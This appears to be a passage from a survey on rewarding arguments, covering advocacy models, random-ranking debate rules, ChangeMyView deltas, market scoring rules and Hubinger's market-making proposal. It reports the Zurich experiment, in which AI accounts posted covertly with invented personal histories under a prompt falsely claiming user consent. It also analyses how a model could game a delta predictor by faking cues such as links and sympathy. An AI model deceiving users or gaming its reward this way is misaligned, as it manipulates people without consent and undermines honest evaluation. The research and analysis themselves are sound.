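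Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, explains when a decision maker can treat silence as an admission. If everyone knows that sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the seller with the best goods will do so, and buyers will think less of those who stay silent. The seller with the second-best goods then has to prove their quality too, and so on down to the worst. But if some sellers have no proof, a seller with poor goods can stay silent and pass for one of them. An advocate's silence is ambiguous in the same way, because it is always possible that his search for evidence failed.

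### Searching in turn

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, gave the advocates two periods in which to search. They assume that advocates cannot hide evidence, and ask what it costs to keep both of them searching. Evidence for each side exists with probability α, and a search finds existing evidence with probability q. The first search therefore succeeds with probability x = αq. An advocate who fails has reason to doubt that the evidence exists, so his chance in the second period falls to

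$$\hat{x} = q\,\frac{\alpha(1-q)}{1-\alpha q}$$

If α and q are both one half, x is 1/4 and x̂ is 1/6.

Suppose both advocates search at the same time, and A's advocate finds evidence in the first period. B's advocate can no longer win and can at best restore the status quo, so he will stop searching unless he is paid for that outcome. But the status quo also results when nobody finds anything, so paying for it rewards idleness too, and the bonus for winning has to rise to compensate. The cheapest scheme that keeps both searching pays each advocate K/x̂ for the status quo. If one side wins, its advocate gets 2K/x̂ and the other gets nothing. The total is the same whatever the decision, as in a two-player debate that divides the judge's votes between the players.

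With the numbers above, each advocate expects 6K for searches that cost him 1.75K on average. The difference of 4.25K is a *rent*, meaning pay beyond what the effort requires. Beniers and colleagues prove that if the decision maker tried to save money by offering the trailing advocate a new contract after the first period, both advocates would postpone their searches to the second period.

Rents fall to zero if the advocates search in turn. A's advocate searches first, and the decision maker sees the result before setting the terms for B's advocate. If the first search finds evidence for A, she offers B's advocate a bonus of K/x if the status quo is kept. If it finds none, she offers him K/x if the decision favors B. Either way, he earns the bonus exactly when his search succeeds. His pay is in effect a verdict-flip reward, because he earns it by moving the decision from where the first advocate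 left it. The rule works well here because nobody speaks after him and his evidence is useful whether or not the first advocate found any.

Saving money this way either takes longer or reduces searching. With two periods, each side searches once instead of twice. With four periods, each side searches twice, and each advocate's rent is 0.5K because the bonus must still be large enough to justify a second attempt after a failure. Beniers and colleagues see this order in European budgets, where spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

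When one task follows another, hiring a single agent for both can also be cheaper. *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2012) studies pairs of tasks in which success at the first makes effort on the second less effective. The second task then needs a larger bonus, and an agent who will do both works harder at the first to earn it. However, the model lets pay depend on the outcome of each task, which is impossible when an employer can reward only the final decision.

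### Measuring evidence the judge never hears

In *Advocates*, each side either has evidence or doesn't. In many disputes, both sides have some, and the question is who has more. A judge with limited time cannot hear it all, but limiting the evidence doesn't necessarily favor the wrong side. Kusterer, with Achim Wambach and Florian Gössl, modeled a merger case in which the firms have much more at stake than the regulator. If the judge accepts evidence on all three issues in the case, the regulator may give up searching for it. If she accepts evidence on only two, the regulator can match the firms, and her decision may improve.

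*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) showed that a judge can learn which side has more evidence while hearing very little of it. In its example, a politician wants to know whether productivity has more often risen or fallen when the minimum wage increased. She distinguishes 200 cases, each a historical period in a particular country, and believes the minimum wage increased in 40 of them. She believes 32 of the 40 support one side and 8 the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know every case. She has time to check four examples from each economist.

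Both economists can easily produce four good examples, so she learns nothing from the examples themselves. But the economist with 32 examples has far more choice about which four to submit. If she announces that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names, that economist is more likely to have some. Because the criterion has nothing to do with wages, it favors a side only through the number of examples that side has.

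A random ranking uses the same idea more thoroughly. Before hearing from either economist, the politician randomly ranks every set of four examples that either might submit and publishes the ranking. She promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked set he truthfully can, without needing to know what his opponent has. The politician checks the eight examples and compares the two ranks.

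Thirty-two examples make 35,960 different sets of four, while eight examples make only 70. The highest-ranked of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to be any of them, so the wrong economist wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. The same calculation for smaller limits shows how much depends on ranking whole sets instead of single examples:

| Examples allowed from each side | Sets available with 32 | Sets available with 8 | Chance that the wrong side wins |
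|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

The winner takes everything, yet the reward depends on all the evidence a side holds, including the 28 examples that its economist never mentions. The economist has no reason to destroy an example or hide it from himself, because each one gives him more to choose from, whereas a speaker in formal argumentation can sometimes gain by hiding an argument. The reward does not identify good examples, because the winning four are the ones that the politician's random ranking favored.

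The low error rate also depends on how lopsided the split is. If the 40 cases were split 22 to 18, the wrong side would win about 29% of the time. And if the politician had time for nine examples from each side, she would not need a ranking, because one economist would run out after eight.

### Error bounds and the difficulty of a perfect rule

Heckett and Conitzer prove that a ranking of this kind works whenever the right side usually has many more possible arguments. Let C_w be the collection of arguments open to the side that should win, and C_l the collection open to the side that should lose. In the wage case, each "argument" is a set of four examples. Provided that at least one side has something to submit, some ranking has an error of at most

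$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|C_l|}{|C_w|+|C_l|}\right]$$

where the average covers all the situations that the judge considers possible. This holds in the private-information setting, in which neither side can see what the other has. If the right side always has at least m arguments and the wrong side at most n, the error is at most n/(m + n). No rule can do much better in general, because Heckett and Conitzer construct a debate in which every rule has an error of at least n/2m.

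A judge can do better in the common-knowledge setting, where each side knows exactly which arguments the other has. Expert economists who know the whole historical record are an example. The politician now randomly highlights about 0.45% of the possible sets, separately for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, she tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner.

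The economist with 32 examples will have about 162 highlighted sets, and his opponent will usually have none. If the opponent has one, about half of the 162 will beat it, and the stronger economist can pick one of those because he knows the opponent's set. The politician chooses correctly at least 99.99% of the time. As m/n grows, the error in this setting falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in m/n, while in the private-information setting it can fall only in proportion to n/m.

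Extra arguments can do harm if they make it harder for a side to infer what its opponent holds. In one example, there are three possible arguments, each of which beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the wrong side holds one argument and the right side holds only the one that beats it, the judge can design a rule that always leads to the correct decision. If the right side holds all three, it can no longer infer its opponent's argument from its own, and the judge will err at least one time in six under any rule.

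These models take the supply of examples as fixed. If people have to look for evidence, seeing their rivals may change how much they look. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who knew nothing about their peers sometimes gathered more evidence under competitive rewards than under noncompetitive ones. When participants saw both their peers' strategies and their results, they gathered less under competition. So people may gather less evidence in the setting where a judge can measure it most accurately.

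Heckett and Conitzer also asked how hard it is to find the best rule. A computer can calculate a given rule's error in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. But deciding whether any rule has zero error is *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient method for every case would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. This result applies in both information settings. A judge can still use a random ranking, which has a small error but requires no search for the best rule.

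Size is a more practical obstacle. A full table of outcomes for the wage debate would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. A computer program could assign the ranks by formula and go through 35,960 sets in moments. But there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand, too many for either economist to search. If each could try only a million sets, both would have about the same chance of holding the highest-ranked one, and the contest would no longer measure evidence. An economist with a faster computer would also have an advantage.

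### Checked examples, kept promises and the meaning of a count

The wage case assumes that the politician verifies all eight examples and that an economist who submits a false one loses at once. The judges in debate training could not reliably tell whether an objection was false, so false objections often succeeded. Verification also has to rule out double counting, which the politician did by fixing her list of 200 periods beforehand. If the economists could choose where each period began and ended, the one with eight examples could split each into four true but redundant ones, and his chance of winning would rise from 0.2% to 50%.

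The politician also has to keep her promise to rule for the economist with the higher-ranked set, even when she finds the other economist's four examples more convincing. If the economists expect her to break it, they will submit their most persuasive examples instead of their highest-ranked ones, and the ranking will stop working. Such a promise is easier to guarantee with software than with a politician.

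*Advocates* requires less of the decision maker, who commits to the payments but takes whatever decision the evidence favors. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, contrast *Advocates* with their own model, in which she cannot commit even to paying according to the outcome.

An arbitrary order can occasionally work without any promise. Lipman describes a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can prove only one of a product's attributes to a buyer. If sellers always show the first good attribute on a fixed list, a buyer who sees the third knows that the first two are bad and lowers her offer, so a seller has no reason to skip ahead. But sellers may also end up showing any good attribute at random, and then the buyer learns only that there is at least one.

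The most doubtful assumption is that the side with more examples is right. Heckett and Conitzer define the side that should win in the wage case as the one with more historical examples, so their error rate measures mistakes about the count. Thirty-two cases of rising productivity would not show that minimum wages caused the rise, since governments may prefer to raise the minimum wage when the economy is already doing well. Counting suits questions about how often something happened, but it suits mathematical proofs badly because one real mistake outweighs any number of correct steps. Counting could even help a dishonest debater in the situation Kovařík and Carey described, where a right answer faces many true but misleading objections.

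The judge does not need to count arguments when a single refutation can settle the matter. Lipman gives an example from his work with Seppi, in which one lawyer wants high damages and the other wants low ones. The second lawyer can disprove any one false figure, but only one. The first lawyer names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the second disproves it. If he does, she adopts the second lawyer's figure. The first lawyer therefore names the true amount, since his opponent would refute any other figure and substitute a lower one. The rule fails if both lawyers must speak at the same time, because the second must hear the claim before he can choose what to disprove.

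## ChangeMyView, a forum that credits changing someone's mind

The judges in these economic models choose between positions that other people argue for, but on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, the judge is the person whose own opinion is in dispute. She posts a view, gives her reasons, and invites strangers to argue against it. If a reply changes her mind, she awards its author a *delta*, named after the mathematical symbol for change. Deltas have no monetary value, but a public leaderboard shows who has earned the most.

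### What earns a delta

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists nine forum rules, four for posts and five for comments. A poster must personally hold the view, explain it in at least 500 characters, and be available to start replying within three hours. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Anyone whose view has "changed in some way" should award a delta, so partial changes count.

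Any user can award a delta, not just the original poster, and has to explain what changed, according to The Next Web (2019). Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, studied 3,051 posts and found that about a fifth of the credited comments received their delta from someone other than the original poster. A moderator explained in a comment on Econlib's *Change My View* (2015) that DeltaBot, the program that records deltas, rejects any award to the person who started the discussion. A poster therefore earns no delta for defending a correct view, even if she persuades her challengers to give up theirs.

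One post can produce several deltas. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) found an average of 1.5 on posts where the poster awarded any. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reproduces a discussion in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. The poster gave one delta to a reply arguing that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments, and another to a reply that suggested paying all teachers more. The poster did not withdraw the original proposal in either acknowledgement. Still, only about 1% of the 5.8 million replies examined in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) earned a delta.

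The delta is therefore a loose form of verdict-flip reward. Both reward an argument, however good, only if it changes the judge's mind. But under a pure verdict-flip reward, the timing of the change determines a single winner, while on ChangeMyView the judge chooses the winners herself and can name as many as she likes. In the parcel case, she could credit the log as well as the lease once she realised she had needed both. She also doesn't have to reverse her verdict to award a delta, since a small qualification earns the same single delta as a complete change of mind.

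### Two people with the same point

None of the nine rules covers what happens when two people make the same point. The poster decides, and she may not remember who said it first. *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020) describes a discussion in which a user, given the name Alice, argued that random encounters are a bad feature of video games. Bob replied that old consoles could not handle anything else, and that the feature had lasted because people liked it. Alice disputed the point about consoles and ignored the other. Two others then argued with her about whether random rewards make games addictive and whether fun is subjective. When Ella remarked that many people who like gambling enjoy that sort of mechanic, Alice wrote that she had suddenly become sentimental about random encounters, and Ella got the credit even though Bob had already said that people liked them.

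Guo and colleagues conclude that the comments had a cumulative influence, so that Ella's succeeded because of the earlier ones. A simpler explanation also fits the example, since Ella's version was more specific and Bob had attached his to a claim that Alice thought was false. Their broader statistical evidence is that a model that treated each discussion as a sequence predicted deltas better than models that treated comments separately, by 4% on one standard measure and 9% on another. This result is consistent with cumulative influence but does not prove it.

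A delta can also go to the wrong comment. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, point out that a poster may read a comment, remain unconvinced, talk to other people, and then return to the first comment and give it a delta. To credit whatever had led the poster to reconsider, they reconstructed the order in which each poster had probably read the comments and assigned such a delta to the last one read before the award. This makes the delta much closer to a pure verdict-flip reward, and it has the same weakness because the first comment now gets nothing, even if the poster needed both.

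### Early and late arguments

Tan and colleagues collected every discussion from January 2013 to August 2015, more than 20,000 in all. To study how discussions unfold, they kept those with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. In about 70% of these, the poster awarded no delta.

On posts with at least ten challengers, each of the first two was about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The advantage of speaking early remained among first-time participants, so it doesn't come only from regular users, who may see posts sooner and argue better.

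This advantage for early replies has two plausible explanations, with different implications for a credit rule. Early challengers may use up the obvious objections, leaving the tenth challenger with only redundant arguments that deserve less credit. Or the poster may have stopped reading closely, so that even a good late argument goes unrewarded. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone who wants deltas has reason to reply quickly, which discourages withholding arguments but also discourages taking time to check sources.

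Larger groups of challengers changed more minds, but each additional challenger added less, as one would expect if their arguments were partly substitutes. Tan and colleagues also compared threads that grew from a single direct reply and had the same total number of replies. Threads with one challenger succeeded more often than those with several. The extra challengers may have added nothing to the original point or contradicted it, or weak opening replies may have attracted more challengers.

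Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the poster succeeded more often than those who wrote only once, but the success rate fell to about one in 3,000 at five replies, and none of the 129 challengers who made six or more succeeded. Part of this pattern is selection, since exchanges get that far only when the earlier replies have failed. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* found that people at the top of the leaderboard argue back and forth more than equally active users do. This is compatible with the low success rate of long exchanges, because that rate compares exchanges rather than people.

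Although early challengers do best, the delta usually comes after a lot of discussion. Dambanemuya and colleagues counted an average of 58 replies before a challenger received one, though the number varied very widely. Many of those replies belong to separate threads that the poster may have skipped, so not all of them helped change the poster's mind. But some probably did, as Bob's may have, and the people who wrote them get no credit unless the poster thinks of them.

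The same study suggests that some challengers benefit from other people's earlier contributions. Successful challengers had replied to others more, and received fewer replies themselves, than unsuccessful challengers who had used similar vocabulary. Dambanemuya and colleagues suggest that the successful challengers may explore several viewpoints before combining them into a stronger argument. After winning a delta, a challenger received about two more replies than expected from the comparison group, even when the researchers left out replies to the winning comment. Credit seems to bring attention, which could make the next delta easier to win. None of these findings comes from an experiment, and neither research team claims to have shown cause and effect.

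### What winning comments look like

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful line of argument with a similarly worded unsuccessful one from the same discussion. In one pair, both replies opposed a driver who wanted to choose his own speed. The first asked who would define reckless driving and how courts would assign blame. The second, which succeeded, described the danger of cars travelling at very different speeds.

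The second reply was also longer, and length was generally a strong clue. Choosing between the two opening replies by word count alone gave the right answer about 60% of the time in 807 new pairs. A model that measured how each reply's words overlapped with the poster's reached about 65%. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post, which may mean they brought in new information or a new perspective. They also used calmer language and more links. These differences remained when the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one.

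Evidence on whether concessions help persuade is mixed. Musi and colleagues found that challengers granted the other person's point before disagreeing almost equally often in winning and losing comments, but they examined only passages marked by "but", "though", "however" or "while". *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), which used language models to help classify replies by strategy, found that concession and empathy substantially increased the predicted chance of a delta, while head-on refutation and attacks on credibility reduced it. If that is right, the delta encourages concession, which debate training discouraged by reducing the trained critic's reward whenever it conceded.

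Crediting changed minds also leaves some accurate criticism unrewarded. Jo and colleagues noticed that challengers often correct minor points in a poster's reasoning, and that this seldom changes the poster's view, "regardless of the validity of the points". A surviving-claim reward would credit those corrections.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post on ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 Reddit contributions. For the community-aligned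 condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write like earlier comments that had earned deltas.

For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A language model picked a winner through pairwise knockout rounds, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes later. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
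|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, tuned on comments with deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments did three to six times as well as human ones. This comparison is less secure than the one between conditions, because the researchers did not assign human comments at random. People choose which posts to answer, and few of them write 16 drafts. The AI accounts also replied early, although the draft paper reports that adjusting for reply time did not change the result. The analysis includes only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received an AI comment, because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared. The human figure is generous in one respect, though, because it counts a comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, and so also credits people whose comments helped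 a later reply persuade someone.

Personal information made no detectable difference. The model tuned on successful comments did only about half as well as the generic condition, a discouraging result for teaching persuasion by imitation. The draft does not explain the result, and tuning may not be the only cause, since the other two conditions drew on three different models. But there are reasons to expect this kind of tuning to work poorly. Some of the successful comments owed their delta to being early or to earlier arguments by others, and the model learned to imitate those comments too. Imitation also makes a model write more like people on the forum, who seldom change anyone's mind.

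The accounts used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts posing as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that a prompt given to the models falsely stated that the users had consented. The draft mentions neither fact, so readers can't tell from it how many deltas the accounts won with false testimony. It does report that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments.

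The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in late April 2025 and called it unauthorized. They objected that nobody had consented and that the forum bans AI-generated comments. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologized for breaking the rule but called the study "crucial" because of the topic's importance to society.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had given the lead researcher a warning. It later emerged that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes that the researchers did not make. The university told Retraction Watch that future studies would face stricter review (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*). It told 404 Media that the committee's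 decisions were not legally binding and that the researchers would not publish their results (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts.

### Persuasion without truth

A delta records that someone reported a change of mind, not whether the new view is closer to the truth. For many posts, such as the one on teachers' pay, no answer key could settle that. Even when a question has a factual answer, the delta rate is weak evidence about it.

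Suppose 100 people post answers to yes-or-no factual questions, and 60 of them are right. Thirty award a delta and switch to the other answer. If 25 of those 30 were wrong at the start, the number of right answers rises from 60 to 80. If only 10 of them were wrong, it falls to 50. The delta rate is 30% in both cases. More generally, let q be the share of posters who start out right, a the chance that a right poster switches, and b the chance that a wrong one does. Then

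$$\text{delta rate} = (1-q)\,b + q\,a$$

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-q)\,b - q\,a$$

A commentator who triples both a and b triples the delta rate and the change in accuracy, but that change may be a gain or a loss. The Zurich draft estimates only the delta rate, so its results are evidence that AI can change people's minds, but not that it leaves them better informed. To measure the change in accuracy, researchers would need questions with known answers and a record of what each person believed before and after, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues on human judges of debates.

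The forum's rules make this problem worse because every direct reply must challenge the post or ask a question, so commenters earn deltas by moving people away from whatever they first believed. Someone with strong evidence for a correct post has nothing to gain by offering it. Their best strategy is to find a weak point in the post and criticize it. This may do little harm among people, because a poster can be wrong about a detail and right overall, and the forum exists to expose people to opposing views. But a model trained to maximize deltas would learn to argue against views whether or not they are true.

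False testimony is a particularly easy way to win an undeserved delta. A poster can check a link but not a stranger's account of being assaulted. If the account changes her mind, she awards the delta for what she believes is evidence. A designer could require sources, but that would also exclude real experience, which is often what a poster lacks.

Judges also differ in what they find persuasive. Guo and colleagues asked 29 American military reservists to rate the persuasiveness of comments from 72 discussions on a five-point scale. Comments with a delta averaged 3.4 and those without averaged 3.2, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other. A delta reflects how well an argument suited one reader, so even as a measure of persuasiveness it only partly applies to other readers.

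### From predicting deltas to earning them

In the Zurich experiment, the researchers tuned the model to imitate comments that had already earned deltas, but they never updated it on the deltas it won itself. They also did not test how much the tournament contributed, since all three conditions used it.

Two 2026 studies of the forum's discussions have models predict deltas instead of earning them. Freeborn and colleagues had language models forecast, halfway through a discussion, whether a delta would follow. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses Tan and colleagues' pairs to test whether recognising particular persuasion strategies helps a model pick the winner.

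A predictor of this kind could easily be used as a reward, because it can score thousands of drafts without a human reader. A model would then be trained to produce the clues the predictor relies on. In comments that people wrote for their own reasons, links are associated with success, perhaps because people who add them have done some research. A model rewarded for links can add them without doing the research, and one rewarded for sympathy can express it on either side of any question. This would be judge hacking of the kind seen in trained debates, except that the judge is a prediction of how a reader would respond, and no actual reader sees the drafts or can object to them.

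## Paying for each shift in the judge's belief

A belief-shift reward, unlike a delta, can depend on how far the judge's belief moved and whether it moved towards the truth. Economists developed the main version for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event and the price serves as a forecast.

### The market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the *market scoring rule* in the early 2000s. A sponsor announces a question and a starting probability. Participants take turns, and each may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the sponsor learns the answer, she pays each participant the score of the probability they left behind minus the score of the one they found. A participant who made the forecast worse must pay her. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) explain in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that this is theoretically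 equivalent to a market in shares that pay one dollar if the event happens.

The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the right answer. If the first t participants have brought that probability to pₜ, participant t receives

$$\log_2 p_t - \log_2 p_{t-1}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*. Doubling the probability of the right answer earns 1 bit, and halving it costs 1 bit. When the sponsor adds up the payments to all T participants, every probability between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only two terms remain:

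$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log_2 p_t - \log_2 p_{t-1}\right) = \log_2 p_T - \log_2 p_0$$

On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can therefore never owe more than 1 bit.

In the parcel case, the judge's probability of delivery rose from 20% to 30% after the log, 70% after the lease and 90% after the photograph. If the parcel arrived, their holders gain 0.6, 1.2 and 0.4 bits respectively, a total of 2.2. If it never arrived, they lose 0.2, 1.2 and 1.6 bits, a total of 3. Unlike the quadratic score, the logarithmic score has no limit on losses. If the photograph had moved the judge from 70% to 99% and the parcel never arrived, the photograph's holder would have lost 4.9 bits.

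The rule also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a participant believes that the answer is yes with probability 70% and finds the forecast at 50%. She can expect to gain 0.12 bits if she moves it to 70%, but to lose 0.35 bits if she moves it to 95%. In a debate, the judge sets the probability instead of the speaker, but the incentive is similar. If we consider only one speech, the speaker's expected reward is highest when the judge ends up believing what she believes. The critics in debate training had no such incentive, because they weren't penalized for a failed bluff.

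Kong and Schoenebeck prove a simple formula for what an honest contribution earns on average. Let W be the answer, h everything that participants have said so far, and U the remaining uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. A participant who reveals the evidence X can expect

$$U(W \mid h) - U(W \mid h, X)$$

This quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between the evidence and the answer.

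### Two speakers and one bit

These payments depend heavily on who speaks first, as the coin-toss examples of substitutes and complements show. If both speakers saw the toss that settles the question, the first to speak moves the judge's forecast from 50% to 100% and earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, while the second earns 0.

If two debaters each know the result of a separate coin toss and the judge must forecast whether the results differ, the first debater to reveal a result leaves the forecast at 50% and earns 0. The second moves it to 100% or 0% and earns 1 bit.

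| What the speakers hold | First speaker | Second speaker | Shapley value of each | Difference reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same coin | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One coin each | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives each speaker half a bit in either case, so neither has a reason to care who goes first. The market scoring rule gives the first speaker the whole bit in one case and nothing in the other.

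Evidence can also combine both patterns. Chen and Waggoner describe two speakers who both know the answer to one question and each hold one of the two coins needed to answer another. Each would want to announce the shared answer immediately and keep quiet about the coin. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result of theirs in which a single bit combines both patterns, so its holder does best by revealing part of it at once and the rest at the end.

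### Rushing and waiting

Chen and Waggoner worked out when traders in such a market will speak. In their model, all traders start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly and want the highest expected payment. They take turns in a fixed order, and a trader may have more than one turn.

Their results need two conditions. Different evidence must always lead to different forecasts, so that other traders can work out what someone knows from the forecast they post. The evidence must also be substitutes or complements in a strict sense. Each piece must lose value (for substitutes) or gain value (for complements) as more becomes known, even if the addition is only a vague hint about someone else's evidence.

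Traders rush if their evidence is substitutes. In every equilibrium, each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn. They delay if the evidence is complements. When the traders are ordered by their last turns, each one after the first reveals nothing until the previous trader in that order has taken their last turn. The result for complements covers only equilibria in which traders also respond sensibly to unexpected moves. Chen and Waggoner also prove that if the evidence does not meet the strict definition of substitutes, rushing is not an equilibrium for some order of turns, and likewise for complements and delay. They extend the reasoning to question-and-answer forums, where people choose when to post.

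Chen and Waggoner looked for a scoring rule that would turn any given evidence into substitutes, so that everyone would speak immediately, and found that this is impossible in general.

In the smallest version of the problem, Alice may speak first and last, and Bob speaks once in between. Bob should reveal everything in his only turn, while Alice has to decide whether her evidence will be worth more before or after his. Kong and Schoenebeck define substitutes and complements more narrowly here. Alice's and Bob's pieces of evidence are substitutes if they are independent once the answer is known, like reports from two witnesses who make separate mistakes, and complements if they are independent before anyone knows the answer.

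Suppose Alice and Bob are witnesses who are each right 80% of the time, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Alice's testimony is worth 0.28 bits if she speaks first but only 0.18 after Bob's, so she should speak first. If they instead hold one coin each, Alice's is worth 0 bits before Bob's and 1 bit after it, so she should wait. Kong and Schoenebeck show that Alice cannot do better by splitting her evidence between her two turns. They assume that speakers may hide evidence but not misreport it.

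With the coins, however, Bob has no positive reason to cooperate, because he earns nothing whether he reveals his result or stays silent. He also has to show the coin itself, since Alice could learn nothing about it from a forecast of 50%. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore assume that speakers disclose their evidence along with their forecasts. This is realistic for a debate, where speakers give arguments instead of numbers, but it does not give Bob an incentive to speak.

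### Agreeing too early

If Alice and Bob only announce probabilities, they will both say 50% and agree at once, even though together they could settle the question. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a *false consensus*. Their main theorem is that it can't happen when the pieces of evidence are substitutes, which are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose n people have been talking, and none holds private evidence worth more than ε bits by itself. If their evidence is substitutes, all of it together is worth at most nε bits.

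A judge could use this as a stopping rule. If five witnesses have independent sources of error and none can expect to earn more than 0.01 bits by speaking again, ending the discussion loses at most 0.05 bits. If everyone announces an honest belief at each turn, they reach that point within 2/ε rounds for a threshold of ε, or 200 rounds here, because every round without near agreement reduces the limited uncertainty about the answer.

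With complements, the rule fails completely. Neither coin is informative alone, so ε is 0, yet stopping loses a whole bit. The holders of the log and the lease could leave a judge in much the same position, because each document seems irrelevant on its own. The order of speaking can then also affect the conclusion. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) uses this to model pictures that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In this model, different orders of messages can end in different false consensuses with complements, whereas every order leads to the same interpretation with substitutes.

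One possible remedy is to reward evidence separately from shifts in belief. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) modifies the logarithmic rule so that a trader can submit evidence, a forecast or both. The reward for evidence is proportional to the market's uncertainty when the evidence is submitted. Under such a rule, Bob could earn something for showing his coin while the forecast was at 50%, even though the forecast did not move.

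But the sponsor must then supply a measure of how good the evidence is. Hossain and colleagues require only that this measure is never negative and never falls when someone adds evidence. They suggest it could ignore items that resemble earlier ones, to limit redundant submissions. Their traders already have their evidence, so the model leaves out the cost of searching that was central to *Advocates*.

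### When nobody learns the answer

All of these payments depend on the truth becoming known. Some markets avoid this requirement by basing payments on what other participants report, as in peer prediction. A trainer with a judge can more simply ask the judge how useful each argument was.

The difficulty is deciding when to ask. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an evaluator thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A speaker knows a striking fact that would raise her estimate to 40%, and also some context that would bring it back down to 20%. Suppose the evaluator values information by how much it seems to have improved her forecast, judged by what she believes immediately after hearing it. Calculated in bits, the speaker's options are:

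| What the speaker reveals | Evaluator's new belief | Value as she sees it at once | Expected value when the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact only | 40% | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| The fact and its context | 20% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Leaving out the context makes the speaker look seven times as helpful, even though every word of the argument is true and the evaluator ends up with a worse forecast than she started with. If she rewarded the speaker based on the actual outcome, the speaker would do better to include the context.

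The evaluator can partly solve this problem by waiting until the end to value both contributions. Suppose a second speaker reveals the context, and the evaluator's final belief is 20%. She now gives the misleading first speaker −0.07 bits and the second speaker 0.13, which is more than the whole discussion was worth. This works only if someone who knows the context gets a turn.

### A model that predicts the judge's final belief

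Evan Hubinger had earlier proposed a way to train models on this principle in *AI safety via market making* (2020), which uses two models and a human judge. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the discussion, and the arguer writes whatever will change that forecast most. The predictor updates its forecast after each argument, and the two take turns until the forecast settles. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the predictor for how close each forecast comes to that probability, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the forecast.

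Suppose the arguer submits the forged photograph of the parcel. The photograph alone would convince the judge. But if a later argument is going to expose the forgery, a well-trained predictor will predict that the judge won't believe the photograph in the end, so the forecast doesn't change and the arguer gets no reward. The threat of a rebuttal can therefore deter a lie before anyone has made the rebuttal.

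Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event a market is about. The trader profits by pushing the probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price still doesn't move, the trader must have no way left to change the outcome. Similarly, a settled forecast should be what the judge would believe after hearing every persuasive argument, including ones nobody has made. After training, the developer keeps the predictor to answer questions and discards the arguer.

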